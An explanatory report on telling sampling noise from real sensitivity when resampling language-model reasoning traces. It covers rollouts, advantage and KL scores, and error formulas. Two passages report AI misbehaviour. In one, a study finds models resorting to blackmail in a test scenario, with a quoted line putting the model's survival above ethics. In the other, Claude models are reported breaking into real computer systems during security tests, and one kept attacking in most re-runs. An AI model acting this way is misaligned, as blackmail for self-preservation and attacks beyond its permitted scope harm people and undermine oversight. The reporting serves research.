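# Sampling noise and real sensitivity in language model reasoning traces

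## Why the likely answer seems to change at every step

A large language model is a computer program that writes text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. It assigns a probability to every token that could come next, draws one at random using those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process. Many current models write out a long stretch of working, called a reasoning trace, before they give an answer. Because every token in the trace is drawn at random, the same question can lead to many different traces and to more than one final answer.

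Researchers use resampling to find where in a reasoning trace the answer formed. They cut the trace off after each step, have the model complete it many times from that point, and count the final answers. The counts nearly always differ from one step to the next, but a difference alone does not show that the latest step affected the answer, because sampling noise would make the counts differ even if the step had no effect.

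### From single tokens to a curve

*Speech and Language Processing*, a textbook by Jurafsky and Martin (2026), gives a simplified example in which the phrase "So long and thanks for" is followed by "all" with probability 0.44, "the" with 0.33, "your" with 0.15 and "that" with 0.08. A program that always takes the most probable token (greedy decoding) produces the same text whenever it starts from the same text. Most systems instead sample, which means they pick each token at random according to its probability, so "the" would come up here about one time in three. A setting called the temperature changes the probabilities. At a temperature of 0.5 the probability of "all" rises to 0.59, and at 0.1 it rises to 0.95, which is close to greedy decoding.

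A single sampled token can change the final answer. *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation* (Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a model that has to name the current British head of state and begins its reasoning with "The current year is". The reasoning leads to Queen Elizabeth if the next token is 2021 and to King Charles if it is 2024.

Some invented numbers make the example usable. Suppose that the model writes 2024 with probability 0.6 and 2021 with probability 0.4. After 2024, 98% of continuations end in "King Charles"; after 2021, only 5% do. The question together with the words "The current year is" forms a *prefix*, meaning the prompt plus the trace up to a chosen step. (A step may be a token, a sentence or a paragraph.) A *rollout* is one completion sampled from a prefix through to a final answer. The *outcome distribution* of a prefix is the set of probabilities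 of the different final answers when the model continues from there, and the *value* is the probability of one chosen answer. For "King Charles", the value before the year appears is

0.6 × 0.98 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.608.

Suppose the model wrote 2021 in one trace. If a researcher resamples from each prefix of that trace in turn, the trace is called the *base path*. Along this path, the value for "King Charles" falls from 0.608 to 0.05 in a single token.

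Researchers can't compute these probabilities exactly for a real model, because they would have to account for every possible continuation. Instead, they sample rollouts and count how many end in each answer. If 12 of 20 rollouts from "The current year is" end in "King Charles", the estimated probability is 0.60. They repeat the count at every prefix of the base path and plot the estimates as a curve along the trace.

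### Two explanations of a jagged curve

Curves showing the estimated outcome distribution along a reasoning trace are usually jagged. Two possible explanations are sampling noise and real sensitivity. Sampling noise is the difference between the estimated and true distributions that comes from using a finite number of rollouts. Real sensitivity means that the true distribution changes from one prefix to the next because the model responds to the words just added.

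Sampling noise alone can make a plot jagged. Tossing a fair coin 20 times at each of ten steps might give 45%, 60%, 50%, 35%, 55%, 65%, 40%, 50%, 60% and 45% heads. If these were the shares of one answer in a reasoning trace, the model would seem to shift away from that answer at the fourth step, back toward it over the next two, and away again at the seventh, even though the coin's probability of heads was 50% throughout.

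With 20 tosses of a fair coin per step, two successive steps have the same share of heads only about one time in eight. The shares differ by at least 15 percentage points 43% of the time, and by at least 30 points 8% of the time. A trace of 100 steps will therefore contain, on average, eight jumps of at least 30 points even if the underlying probability never changes. The leading answer also switches between successive steps about a third of the time.

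If we now swap the coin after step 5 for one that lands heads 80% of the time, the expected count rises from 10 to 16. This jump of 30 percentage points is real, but a researcher could not tell it from a chance jump using only the counts at steps 5 and 6. Later steps would help, because the share of heads stays around 80% after the swap, whereas a chance jump is unlikely to last. More tosses per step would also help. With 1,000 tosses, the fair coin's share of heads stays between 47% and 53% about nineteen times in twenty, while the swap still produces a jump of about 30 points.

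In 2024, Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues drew 30 samples per candidate token and interpreted their jagged curves as a sign that generation in OpenAI's GPT-3.5 is "considerably more chaotic" than its confident final answers suggest. In *Forking Fast* (August 2026), Bigelow, Zur and colleagues drew up to 1,000 samples and attributed most of the jaggedness to sampling noise, except for sharp changes at a few forking points.

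Real curves can reflect both sampling noise and real sensitivity, and the share due to noise depends heavily on the number of rollouts. In *The Potential of CoT for Reasoning*, Bachmann, Jiang and colleagues (2026) estimated value (which they call "potential") from 128 rollouts per prefix on competition mathematics problems, and still found typical curves "quite erratic", with sharp rises and sharp drops. If a fair coin is tossed 128 times at each step, the share of heads changes by 30 percentage points between two steps less than once in a hundred thousand times. Sampling noise is therefore not a plausible explanation for a jump that large in their curves, though it could easily explain a change of five points.

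Value estimates are much less certain with only 16 completions. *Fork Where the Model Changes Its Mind* (2026), a paper on reinforcement learning, uses that many at each line break of a long trace. Over the first 26% of the trace, the estimate swings between 0.62 and 1.00 while the text sets up a geometric calculation, makes a mistake and corrects it. The swings could reflect those steps, but they would also fit a constant value of 0.85. If the 128 line breaks are evenly spread, about 33 fall in this stretch. A constant 0.85 would then produce at least one estimate as low as 0.62 in roughly half of all repetitions, and at least one estimate of 1.00 in nine out of ten. Later in the trace the estimate settles at 1 and stays there, which a constant 0.85 would not produce for long. The value therefore rose at some point, but it is much less clear whether it rose and fell with each repair.

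### The step written and the step replaced

Even with unlimited rollouts, "the answer is sensitive to this step" could mean two things. It could mean that the step the model wrote changed the odds, or that the odds would have been different if the model had written a likely alternative instead. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (Du, Hoyle and colleagues, 2026) measures the first as the step's *advantage*, the value after the step minus the value before it.

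In the head-of-state example, writing 2021 has an advantage of 0.05 − 0.608 = −0.558, while replacing 2021 with 2024 raises the value from 0.05 to 0.98, a difference of 0.93. Both numbers are large here, but the two measures can differ much more. Suppose the model writes 2024 with probability 0.97 instead of 0.6. The value before the year is then 0.952, and writing 2024 raises it to 0.98, an advantage of less than 0.03. The curve would look flat at that token on an ordinary plot, even though replacing 2024 with 2021 would still lower the value by 0.93.

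A flat curve is evidence that the written steps left the odds unchanged, but not that the model could have skipped them or that a different token would have been harmless. The value before a step already averages over everything the model might write next, so if the model writes a certain step nearly every time, that average already includes the step's effect. Du and colleagues give the example of a logical expression that a strong model evaluates correctly from any point in its trace. The line that works out a sub-expression is logically necessary, yet its advantage is zero. Bachmann and colleagues warn that a flat stretch may contain a long multiplication that the model can do reliably but still has to do.

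To measure the effect of replacing a sentence, Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, first compare the final answers in 100 rollouts from just before the sentence with those in 100 rollouts that include it. Of the first 100, they then keep only those in which the model wrote a sentence with a different meaning, since a near-copy reveals little about whether the original mattered. This comes closer to measuring a true replacement, but it leaves fewer rollouts. Du and colleagues object that few different sentences turn up when the model is nearly certain what to write. In the 0.97 version of the example, 100 rollouts from "The current year is" would contain about three with 2021, and an estimate based on three rollouts is mostly noise.

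### Naming one sentence as the cause

People read traces to attribute the answer to a particular sentence. Researchers do this to understand how models reason, and software developers do it to find the cause of a failure. *Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) describes a customer-support agent that pays out a refund it should have refused, and a developer who needs to know which step to fix. The step that issues the refund, though the obvious suspect, only carries out a decision made one step earlier. Shah's tool looks for the responsible step by resampling steps and rerunning the agent from there, and it reports a confidence interval for every effect.

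A sentence's wording is a poor guide to its effect. In one trace on a competition geometry problem, Du and colleagues found two sentences that look interchangeable. One raises a possible error in the problem setup, and the other a possible error in the coordinates of point A. The first left the probability of the final answer unchanged, while the second exposed a sign error and raised that probability from about 52% to about 94%.

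In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) studied traces in which models resort to blackmail in a test scenario. Some of those traces contain sentences that seem to state the model's motive, such as "My survival takes precedence over other ethical considerations". When the researchers resampled until such content was gone from the whole trace, the outcome distribution barely changed. Sentences in which the model formed a plan affected the outcome more.

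Counting rollouts is meant to replace trusting the wording, but a careless count is unreliable too. Du and colleagues split their 50 rollouts per step into two halves of 25. They used one half to flag every step that seemed to change the value compared with its immediate neighbour, then repeated the test on the other half. Only 10% to 36% of the flagged steps passed again, depending on the model and settings. Some of the failures may be real effects too small for 25 rollouts to detect twice. That can't explain all of them, because the two halves agreed on the direction of the change in only 51% to 69% of cases, and chance would give about 50%.

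A single trace can mislead readers about how likely its outcome was, as well as what caused it. Anthropic reported in July 2026 that its Claude models had broken into real computer systems during security tests, apparently because they took the systems for part of a simulation. It based this explanation on the models' written reasoning. After a fuller investigation, which included re-running the models from different points in the transcripts, it concluded that it should not have made such strong claims on that basis. In one of the incidents, an internal research model recognised that its target was real and stopped its attack. The model carried on attacking in most of the re-runs, and Anthropic now says that the stop may have been a "lucky outcome". Read alone, the original transcript would suggest that the model corrects itself once it understands the facts.

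## Choosing what to resample and how to score a step

Before drawing any rollouts, a researcher must choose which trace to cut, where to cut it, and which final answers to count. These choices, and the score used afterwards, can make the same sentence look decisive or irrelevant.

### Tokens, sentences or paragraphs

The main reason not to cut at every token is the compute required. *Thought Anchors*, by Bogdan and colleagues, used traces that averaged 144 sentences and 4,208 tokens, or about 29 tokens per sentence. If a rollout is about as long as the part of the trace it replaces, it averages about 2,100 tokens. With 100 rollouts per cut, resampling one such trace takes about 30 million tokens at every sentence and about 885 million at every token. In 2024, Bigelow and colleagues could cut at every token because GPT-3.5's answers were much shorter. They needed about a million tokens per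 base path, which cost roughly two dollars.

Cutting at tokens can reveal forks in unexpected places. In one school mathematics problem, the same researchers found that the leading answer switched between $3,528 and $504 depending on whether the model wrote an opening parenthesis or the word "by". Cutting only at sentence ends would still detect a lasting switch like this, but would attribute it to the whole sentence. Changes within a sentence can also cancel out, because a sentence's advantage is the sum of its tokens' advantages. If one token raises the value from 0.4 to 0.7 and a later one lowers it back to 0.4, the sentence's advantage is zero.

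In *Forking Fast*, Bigelow and colleagues measured how much detail is lost with wider spacing. They compared their estimates with a reference built from 200 rollouts per candidate token at every position, using total variation distance (half the sum of the absolute differences between two distributions, which is 0 if they are identical and 1 if they don't overlap). With 30 rollouts per candidate token, the distance within ten tokens of a forking point was 0.067 when they cut at every fourth token, 0.094 at every eighth and 0.159 at every sixteenth. Spacings of 32 to 64 tokens were hardly any worse, because by then the estimates had effectively missed the fork.

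Bogdan and colleagues chose sentences as a compromise, because sentences are more coherent than tokens and less likely than paragraphs to mix several reasoning steps. Du and colleagues split traces at blank lines, so their steps are closer to paragraphs. Even with these longer steps, the long reasoning traces of a small model, Qwen3-1.7B, had hundreds of steps and sometimes more than a thousand, and Du and colleagues left out traces with more than 600.

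### A greedy or a sampled base path

Bigelow's two studies produce the base path by greedy decoding. This path is reproducible, and each question has only one, so there is no need to choose which trace to analyse. But most systems sample their text, and a greedy path can behave differently from a typical sampled one.

In the head-of-state example, the model writes 2024 with probability 0.6, so the greedy path always contains 2024 and the value for "King Charles" always rises at that token, from 0.608 to 0.98. Among sampled paths, 60% rise to 0.98 and 40% fall to 0.05, so the average stays at 0.608. The average advantage is zero at every step in a sampled trace, because the value before a step is already the average over everything the model might write next. This holds only if the base path and the rollouts use the same sampling settings. Du and colleagues used a temperature of 1.0 for both,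 while *Forking Fast* combines a greedy base path with rollouts at 1.0.

Choosing traces by their outcome also destroys the balance. Suppose a researcher samples many traces in the same example and keeps only those that end in "King Charles". About 97% of them contain 2024, so their average value after the year is

0.967 × 0.98 + 0.033 × 0.05 ≈ 0.95,

up from 0.608 before it. The model has not become any more reliable; the selection produced the rise. Bachmann and colleagues prove the general result: among traces that end in the correct answer, the average value never falls from one token to the next. A rising average over correct traces is therefore no discovery about a model, though single curves can still fall.

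The choice of question matters too. If the model always or never gets a question right, the value for the correct answer cannot change. Bachmann and colleagues therefore concentrate on problems that a model solves only some of the time, so their results describe only problems near the limit of the model's ability. On easier sets of problems, Du and colleagues found a smaller share of traces in which any step clearly changed the odds.

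### Which answers to count

Bachmann and colleagues count how often rollouts reach the correct answer, which suits studying what helps a model succeed. Du and colleagues mostly count how often rollouts reach the original trace's answer, right or wrong. This suits studying why the model answered as it did, and it needs no answer key. Bigelow and colleagues (2024) instead keep the whole distribution of outcomes.

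In one of their traces, the sign of a token's advantage depends on which answer is used to score it. The question involves an American actress born on June 19, 1972. The correct answer, Robin Tunney, is the most likely one until token 34, where the model names Mia Sara as the actress. Nearly all the probability then moves to Mia Sara. Token 34 has a large negative advantage for the correct answer and a large positive one for the trace's final answer.

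In other cases, one of the two scores is zero even though the step changes the answer probabilities. Suppose the correct answer has a probability of 30% before and after a step, while wrong answer A falls from 60% to 10% and wrong answer B rises from 10% to 60%. The advantage for the correct answer is zero. If the trace ends in B, the advantage for the trace's own answer is 0.5, and the step largely explains why the model made this particular mistake.

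Such cases may be common. Du and colleagues applied one test to the same rollouts and found 7,563 steps that clearly changed the odds of the trace's own answer and 3,600 that clearly changed the odds of the correct one. This is probably because the value of the trace's own answer has to end near 1, so something must raise it in a wrong trace, while the value of the correct answer may stay close to zero throughout.

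Researchers who save the final answer of every rollout can count in all three ways without sampling again. They should still choose their main method in advance, because trying several and reporting the most striking result makes it more likely that the result is due to chance.

### Four scores and their formulas

Three of the four common scores use the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one distribution is from another. For distributions P and Q over the possible answers,

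KL(P ‖ Q) = sum over answers of P(answer) × ln[P(answer) / Q(answer)].

It is zero when the distributions are identical, has no upper limit, and usually changes if P and Q swap places.

*Forced-answer importance* measures how much a sentence changes the answer a model gives when interrupted. The researcher stops the model's reasoning just before the sentence and again just after it, each time appending words such as "Therefore, the final answer is", and collects the answers. The score is the KL divergence between the two sets of answers. The method takes little compute because each run needs only a few tokens, but the answer a model gives when interrupted may differ from the one it would reach if it finished reasoning.

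*Resampling importance* lets the model finish. It is the KL divergence between the outcome distributions of neighbouring prefixes:

KL(before the sentence ‖ after the sentence).

*Counterfactual importance* has the same form, but the first distribution includes only the rollouts that pass the filter for a different meaning:

KL(before, different sentence written ‖ after the sentence).

Bogdan and colleagues used a small model to turn each sentence into a vector of 384 numbers. They treated two sentences as different if the cosine similarity of their vectors (1 if the vectors point in the same direction) was below 0.8, the median for pairs of original and resampled sentences.

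*Advantage* is simply the change in value for one chosen answer.

The two versions of the head-of-state example show how far the scores can differ. The figures below assume that every continuation ends in either "King Charles" or "Queen Elizabeth".

| Score | Model writes 2021 (probability 0.4) | Model writes 2024 (probability 0.97) |
|---|---|---|
| Resampling importance | 1.17 | 0.014 |
| Counterfactual importance | 2.84 | 3.52 |
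| Advantage for "King Charles" | −0.558 | +0.028 |

In the right-hand column, counterfactual importance is larger than any score in the left-hand column, while the other two scores are close to zero. Counterfactual importance measures the effect of replacing the year, and the other two measure how much writing the year changed the odds.

Macar and colleagues add a stricter version of counterfactual importance, because an idea left out of one sentence often appears later. Their version keeps only rollouts in which nothing similar to the original sentence appears in the rest of the trace. This comes closer to measuring the effect of removing the idea, but it leaves even fewer rollouts, and those without the idea may be unusual in other ways.

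### Objections to the KL scores

Du and colleagues prefer advantage to KL divergence, and their first objection to KL is that it doesn't show whether a step raised or lowered the probability of the correct answer. If all other rollouts give the same wrong answer, the KL divergence is 0.34 whether a step raises that probability from 0.3 to 0.7 or lowers it from 0.7 to 0.3. The advantage is +0.4 in the first case and −0.4 in the second.

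They also object that KL rises when probability moves among answers that aren't of interest. In the earlier example, two wrong answers swapped probabilities, which gave a KL divergence of 0.90 even though the chance of a correct answer never changed. This is a serious flaw when looking for what helps the model succeed, but it matters less when looking for every step that changed the model's behaviour, since a score based only on the correct answer would miss this one.

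A small KL divergence is easier to interpret than a large one. *Outcome-Grounded Advantage Reshaping for Fine-Grained Credit Assignment in Mathematical Reasoning* (2026) uses Pinsker's inequality to link the two kinds of score. The change in any one answer's probability can't exceed the total variation distance, which in turn can't exceed the square root of half the KL divergence. A true divergence of 0.014 therefore limits the advantage to about 0.08 in either direction for any answer, while a divergence of 0.90 limits it only to about 0.67.

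The third objection is that counterfactual importance rests on very few rollouts when the model is nearly certain what to write. In the 0.97 version of the example, the score is 3.91 if three rollouts contain 2021 and all three end in "Queen Elizabeth". If one of them ends in "King Charles" instead, the score drops to 1.98, and the chance that at least one does is about one in seven. In about 5% of repetitions, no rollout contains 2021, so the score is undefined. Bogdan and colleagues warn that the score's variance is high when fewer than about ten resampled sentences differ from the original.

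Any KL score can become infinite when a possible answer doesn't appear in the sample. After 2024, there is a 13% chance that all 100 rollouts end in "King Charles". The estimated probability of "Queen Elizabeth" is then zero, and the score divides by that zero if any rollout in the comparison group gave that answer. Adding a small constant to every count avoids this, but the score then depends partly on the constant.

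Using advantage doesn't solve the problem of rare alternatives. Du and colleagues show that the effect of writing a step instead of any other step equals

advantage / (1 − probability of the step).

For 2024 in the 0.97 version, this gives 0.028 / 0.03 ≈ 0.93, the same replacement effect as before. But dividing by 0.03 magnifies the error as well as the effect. With 100 rollouts on each side, the typical chance error in the advantage is about 0.026, which becomes 0.85 after the division. The researchers did not test this measure, since it also requires deciding when two differently worded steps count as the same.

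### What *Thought Anchors* found

Bogdan and colleagues compared these scores on DeepSeek's reasoning model R1-Distill-Qwen-14B. They ran it ten times on each of 1,000 problems from MATH, a set of competition-style math questions, and picked ten hard ones that it solved 25% to 75% of the time. For each problem, they took one correct and one incorrect trace, 20 in all, and drew 100 rollouts at every sentence. They left out the end of each trace, where more than 98% of rollouts already agreed.

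One of the problems asks how many binary digits (bits) the base-16 number 66666 has. The model first reasons that each base-16 digit corresponds to four bits, so five digits make 20. That is one too many, because the leading 6 is 110 in binary and needs only three bits. The share of rollouts that reach the correct answer, 19, declines from sentence 6 to sentence 12. It jumps at sentence 13, where the model proposes converting the number to decimal first. The rest of the calculation is routine. The number is 419,430, which lies between 2^18 and 2^19, so it needs 19 bits.

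Sentence 13 has the highest counterfactual importance in the trace, but forced answering misses it. The model doesn't reach 19 until sentence 41, and if it is forced to answer right after sentence 13, the only answer it has worked out is 20. Forced answering would assign the importance to the later arithmetic, although the decision to do that arithmetic is what changed the odds.

The paper lists five sentences that the model resampled in place of sentence 13. Three led to a wrong answer. The other two led to the right answer, and both, like sentence 13, propose converting the number, one explicitly to decimal. If the similarity filter removes those two as near-copies, the success rate without the idea falls from two in five to zero in three. Five sentences are too few to prove much, but they illustrate the filter's purpose.

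The same contrast appears across the 20 traces. The researchers had GPT-4o sort the sentences into eight types. Forced answering ranked calculation sentences, about a third of the total, highest. Counterfactual importance ranked planning sentences and those that express doubt or backtrack above calculations and recalled facts. Sentences that state the final answer scored lowest, which is unsurprising since they come about nine-tenths of the way through, when little is left to change.

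Sampling noise probably didn't create this ranking. Resampling a calculation more often produces a step with much the same meaning, so calculations are scored on fewer rollouts. KL estimates tend to be too high when there are few rollouts, which would move calculations up the ranking, but they still ranked low. The pattern also held when the researchers repeated the work with R1-Distill-Llama-8B on the same ten problems.

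Whether the ranking extends to other settings is less clear. Using advantage and a different test, Du and colleagues found that calculations and expressions of doubt were among the steps most likely to change the odds in correct long reasoning traces from Qwen3-1.7B. Their model, step size and score all differed, so the cause of the disagreement is unknown. A five-day student project on legal reasoning, *understanding reasoning with thought anchors and probes*, found that the most important sentences recalled facts rather than made plans.

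### Do attention patterns agree?

Bogdan and colleagues also looked for important sentences by examining the model's attention, which it uses to draw on earlier tokens when it computes the next one. Attention is divided among many components called attention heads. Some of these, which the researchers call receiver heads, concentrate on a few earlier sentences, mostly plans, expressions of doubt and checks. Switching off the 512 heads that concentrated most, out of the model's 1,920, cut its accuracy from 64% to 28%. Switching off 512 other heads, chosen at random from the same layers, cut it to 37%.

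Comparing attention with resampling required a score for a sentence's effect on later sentences as well as on the answer. The score is the probability that a later sentence, or a close paraphrase, appears when the earlier sentence is present, minus that probability when the model has replaced the earlier sentence. In one trace, a plan to count the 4s among a book's page numbers raised the probability of the sentence "Starting with the 4's" by 0.39.

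Sentences that received more attention from receiver heads tended to have larger effects by this score, but the average rank correlation was only .22 (1 would mean the rankings agree exactly). In a second test, the researchers blocked all attention to one sentence and measured how much the model's predictions changed in each later sentence. Those changes had an average correlation of .20 with the resampling score, and .34 for sentences fewer than five apart.

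Noise in the resampling scores would lower these correlations. As a rough rule, the observed correlation equals the true correlation times the square root of the score's reliability (the correlation between two independent measurements of the same thing). If the reliability were 0.5, an observed correlation of 0.20 would correspond to a true correlation of about 0.28. For the true correlation to be 0.60, the reliability would have to be as low as 0.11.

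Noise is unlikely to be the whole explanation, however. The two attention measures had a correlation of only .19, even though neither involves rollouts. The methods also measure different things. Blocking attention is meant to isolate a sentence's direct effect on a later one, while resampling also includes effects carried by the text in between. This would fit the higher correlation for sentences close together, where there is less text to carry an indirect effect.

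## Calculating how much variation chance alone produces

Every score for a reasoning step is calculated from counts of rollouts, so it includes the sampling noise in those counts. The typical size of that noise depends only on the number of rollouts and the probabilities of the answers, so a researcher can calculate it before running any rollouts.

### The error in one estimate and in a difference

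Score each rollout 1 if it ends in the chosen answer and 0 if it doesn't. If the value at a prefix is p, the score of a single rollout has variance p(1 − p). The estimated value is the average of n independent rollouts, and averaging divides the variance by n. The standard error, which is the typical gap between the estimate and the truth, is the square root of the result:

standard error = √[p(1 − p) / n].

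At p = 0.50, the standard error is 0.071 with 50 rollouts and 0.035 with 200, so halving it takes four times as many rollouts. The error shrinks as p nears 0 or 1. With 50 rollouts, it is 0.057 at p = 0.80 and 0.020 at p = 0.98.

A step's advantage is the difference between two such estimates. Their errors are independent because the two prefixes have separate rollouts, so the variances add. If the step changed nothing and both prefixes have the value p,

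standard error of the difference = √[2p(1 − p) / n].

With 50 rollouts per estimate and p = 0.50, the standard deviation of the difference between two independent estimates is 0.10. A step with no effect will therefore typically seem to move the value by several percentage points, and often by ten or more.

With more than two possible answers, the counts follow a multinomial distribution, which extends coin tossing to several outcomes. Each answer's share still has the standard error given above. But the shares at one prefix are linked, because a rollout that ends in one answer can't end in another. The covariance between the shares of answers j and k is −p_j p_k / n, which makes the gap between two answers noisier than their separate errors suggest:

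standard error of the gap = √{[p_j + p_k − (p_j − p_k)²] / n}.

Suppose the two leading answers have true probabilities of 0.45 and 0.40. With 50 rollouts, the standard error of the gap between their observed frequencies is 0.13, more than twice the true gap of 0.05. The less likely answer will come out ahead in about a third of samples of this size.

### Giving each candidate token its own rollouts

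In *Forking Fast*, Bigelow and colleagues take every possible next token with a probability of at least 0.05, draw S rollouts after each one, and average the results using the token probabilities as weights. The model's next-token distribution supplies the weights exactly, so only the rollouts add noise. If v is the value after a token, the variance of the weighted estimate is

sum over tokens of (token probability)² × v(1 − v) / S.

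In the head-of-state example, the model writes 2024 with probability 0.6 and 2021 with probability 0.4, and the value for "King Charles" is then 0.98 or 0.05. With 30 rollouts per token, the variance is

(0.6² × 0.98 × 0.02 + 0.4² × 0.05 × 0.95) / 30 ≈ 0.00049,

which gives a standard error of 0.022. Drawing the same 60 rollouts directly from "The current year is" would give 0.063. Weighting helps so much here because the choice of year accounts for 87% of the variance in the final answer, and the weights remove that part completely.

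Weighting wastes rollouts when the choice of token doesn't affect the value. Suppose the two candidates have probabilities of 0.95 and 0.05, and the value is the same after both. Half of the 60 rollouts then go to a token with a weight of only 0.05, so the estimate is only as precise as one from 33 ordinary rollouts.

### Two hundred steps and one real shift

An invented example, calculated for this report, shows how these errors affect a whole curve. The trace has 200 steps, with 50 rollouts at each. The true value is 0.50 through step 120 and 0.80 from step 121 onward. Of the 199 pairs of neighbouring steps, 119 have a true value of 0.50 at both steps, 79 have 0.80 at both, and one spans the real shift.

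Two neighbouring estimates differ by 0.20 or more if their counts are at least ten rollouts apart. In the flat stretch at 0.50, this happens by chance in 5.7% of pairs, or 6.8 times on average. In the flat stretch at 0.80, where there is less noise, it happens in 1.8% of pairs, or 1.4 times. The real shift has an 89% probability of producing a rise of at least 0.20. A researcher who lists every jump of 0.20 or more will therefore have about nine entries, of which about eight will be noise from the flat stretches.

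Raising the threshold to 0.30 reduces the number of jumps caused by chance to about 0.4 per trace, but the real shift then falls below the threshold 45% of the time.

Chance jumps also tend to reverse. If the estimate at step 57 happens to be too high, the curve rises at step 57 and then falls at the next step. For this reason, successive differences in a flat stretch have a correlation of −0.5. But a model that makes a mistake and corrects it in the next step produces the same pattern, so a reversal doesn't prove that a jump was noise.

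### The smallest shift that rollouts can detect

Du and colleagues use a standard formula to find how large a difference must be before a test is likely to notice it. A test at the 5% level treats a difference as real if it exceeds 1.96 standard errors. For the test to succeed 80% of the time (a power of 80%), the true difference must be another 0.84 standard errors above that line:

smallest detectable difference = (1.96 + 0.84) × √[2p(1 − p) / n].

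With 50 rollouts, this is 0.28 at p = 0.50 and about 0.17 at p = 0.10. Solving for n gives the number of rollouts needed to detect a difference d:

n = 2p(1 − p) × (2.80 / d)².

Detecting a difference of 0.10 at p = 0.50 takes about 392 rollouts per prefix. The 200-step trace would therefore need 78,400 rollouts instead of 10,000.

These numbers apply only to a single comparison that the researcher chose in advance. If the researcher tests all 199 pairs at the 5% level, about ten will appear significant even if the value never changes. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% by 199, which raises the 1.96 in the formula to 3.66. The smallest detectable difference with 50 rollouts then becomes 0.45, and detecting a difference of 0.10 takes about 1,000 rollouts per prefix. Pooling rollouts from neighbouring steps improves precision with much less compute.

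### Why distances are positive when nothing has changed

Noise in an advantage cancels out over many steps because it can be positive or negative, but noise in a distance can't cancel because a distance is never below zero. The *noise floor* is the average distance between two estimates of the same distribution.

When there are two possible answers, total variation distance is the absolute difference between the two estimated values. The average size of a normally distributed error is about 0.80 times its standard error. If the two answers are equally likely, this gives a noise floor of 1/√(πn).

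When two distributions are close, their KL divergence is roughly half the sum, over the answers, of the squared difference divided by the answer's probability. With K possible answers and n rollouts per distribution, chance alone produces an average KL of about (K − 1)/n. *Monte Carlo convergence of rival samplers* (2013) discusses using the Miller–Madow correction, (K − 1)/(2n), to estimate how far a sample diverges from its exact target distribution. The average here is twice as large because both distributions are samples.

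The table shows what these formulas give when the step between two prefixes has no effect and all answers are equally likely. The smallest detectable difference is calculated for a value of 0.50.

| Rollouts per prefix | Smallest detectable difference | Average total variation distance, 2 answers | Average total variation distance, 5 answers | Average KL, 2 answers | Average KL, 5 answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
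| 30 | 0.36 | 0.10 | 0.21 | 0.033 | 0.13 |
| 100 | 0.20 | 0.056 | 0.11 | 0.010 | 0.040 |
| 1,000 | 0.063 | 0.018 | 0.036 | 0.0010 | 0.0040 |

With 30 rollouts and five equally likely answers, two estimates of the same distribution will differ by about 0.21. A researcher who didn't know this might report that difference as a large effect. In *Forking Fast*, Bigelow and colleagues measured a noise floor of about 0.044 with 200 rollouts per candidate token, close to the 0.040 that the formula gives for two equally likely answers.

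KL estimates from few rollouts tend to be too high. For two samples of sizes n₁ and n₂, chance alone produces an average KL of (K − 1)/2 × (1/n₁ + 1/n₂), where K is the number of possible answers. With two possible answers, this is 0.010 when both samples have 100 rollouts, but 0.055 when a filter has reduced one of them to ten.

The average KL between two samples is infinite because some samples will miss a possible answer. *Estimation of KL Divergence* (2016) raises this problem with the direct estimate and studies an adjusted one instead. The figures in the table describe typical samples, in which every answer appears. For such samples, subtracting (K − 1)/n from the measured KL removes most of the bias, but the correction is rough when some answers are rare.

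### The limit on real movement

The total size of the true value's shifts is also limited, because the true value is a *martingale*. This means that on a trace sampled from the model, its average shift at each step is zero, whatever the text so far, as noted earlier.

Let R be 1 if the trace ends in the chosen answer and 0 if it doesn't, and let v₀ be the value at the start. Once the model has written its final answer, the value equals R. The shifts along the trace must therefore add up to the total change, as Pang and Wang (2026), in *Not All Reasoning Generalizes*, point out in their analysis of reinforcement learning:

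R − v₀ = sum of all the shifts.

Now square both sides and average over many traces from the same prompt. The left side becomes the variance of a yes-or-no outcome, v₀(1 − v₀). The right side becomes the sum of the squared shifts plus the products of different shifts. Each product averages zero, because the earlier shift is already a fixed number when the later one happens, and the later one averages zero. This leaves

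average sum of squared shifts = v₀(1 − v₀).

The right side has a maximum of 0.25, at v₀ = 0.50. If the researcher stops cutting before the final answer, the sum leaves out some of the movement and is smaller, so v₀(1 − v₀) is an upper limit.

*Towards Generation-Efficient Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* (Zhu, Liu and Zhu, 2026) uses the same cancellation to calculate how much accuracy an uncertainty estimate loses when it covers only the beginning of a response. *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*, by the economists Augenblick and Rabin (2019), had already proved the equation for the changing beliefs of an ideal reasoner and used it to test whether people change their minds too much.

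The head-of-state example confirms the result. The value starts at 0.608. Writing the year raises it by 0.372 with probability 0.6 or lowers it by 0.558 with probability 0.4, so the average squared shift is

0.6 × 0.372² + 0.4 × 0.558² = 0.2076.

The rest of the trace contributes another 0.0308 on average. The total is 0.2383 after rounding, which equals 0.608 × 0.392.

### Comparing the limit with the noise

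Augenblick and Rabin also show that measurement error adds twice its variance to the squared movement at each step. They simulated a reasoner who receives 20 signals, and an error about as large as 96 rollouts would produce raised total squared movement by only 8%. Reasoning traces can have hundreds of steps, so the noise adds up to much more.

The following derivation, which applies their result to rollouts, is new. Noise adds 2p(1 − p)/n on average to the squared difference between each pair of neighbouring estimates. In the 200-step example, this comes to 1.70 over the whole trace, and it would be 1.99 if the value stayed at 0.50 throughout. The real shift contributes 0.30² = 0.09, so about 95% of the squared movement in the estimated curve is noise.

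The comparison also gives a rule of thumb. If the value stays near its starting point, the total noise equals the limit on real movement when

rollouts per prefix = 2 × number of neighbouring pairs.

For 200 steps, that is 398 rollouts per prefix. With fewer, noise will usually contribute more than real movement could on an average trace.

Cutting the trace more finely makes this worse, because extra cuts add noise without raising the limit on average real movement. The average trace in *Thought Anchors* has 144 sentences and 4,208 tokens. With a value of 0.50 and 100 rollouts per cut, the noise for such a trace totals 0.72 with cuts at sentences and 21 with cuts at tokens. The limit is 0.25 in both cases.

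The limit applies to the average over traces, so a single trace can go over it. For a starting value of 0.50, Augenblick and Rabin prove that the sum of squared shifts exceeds 2.07 in at most 5% of cases, and their numerical work suggests that the true cutoff is nearer 1.31.

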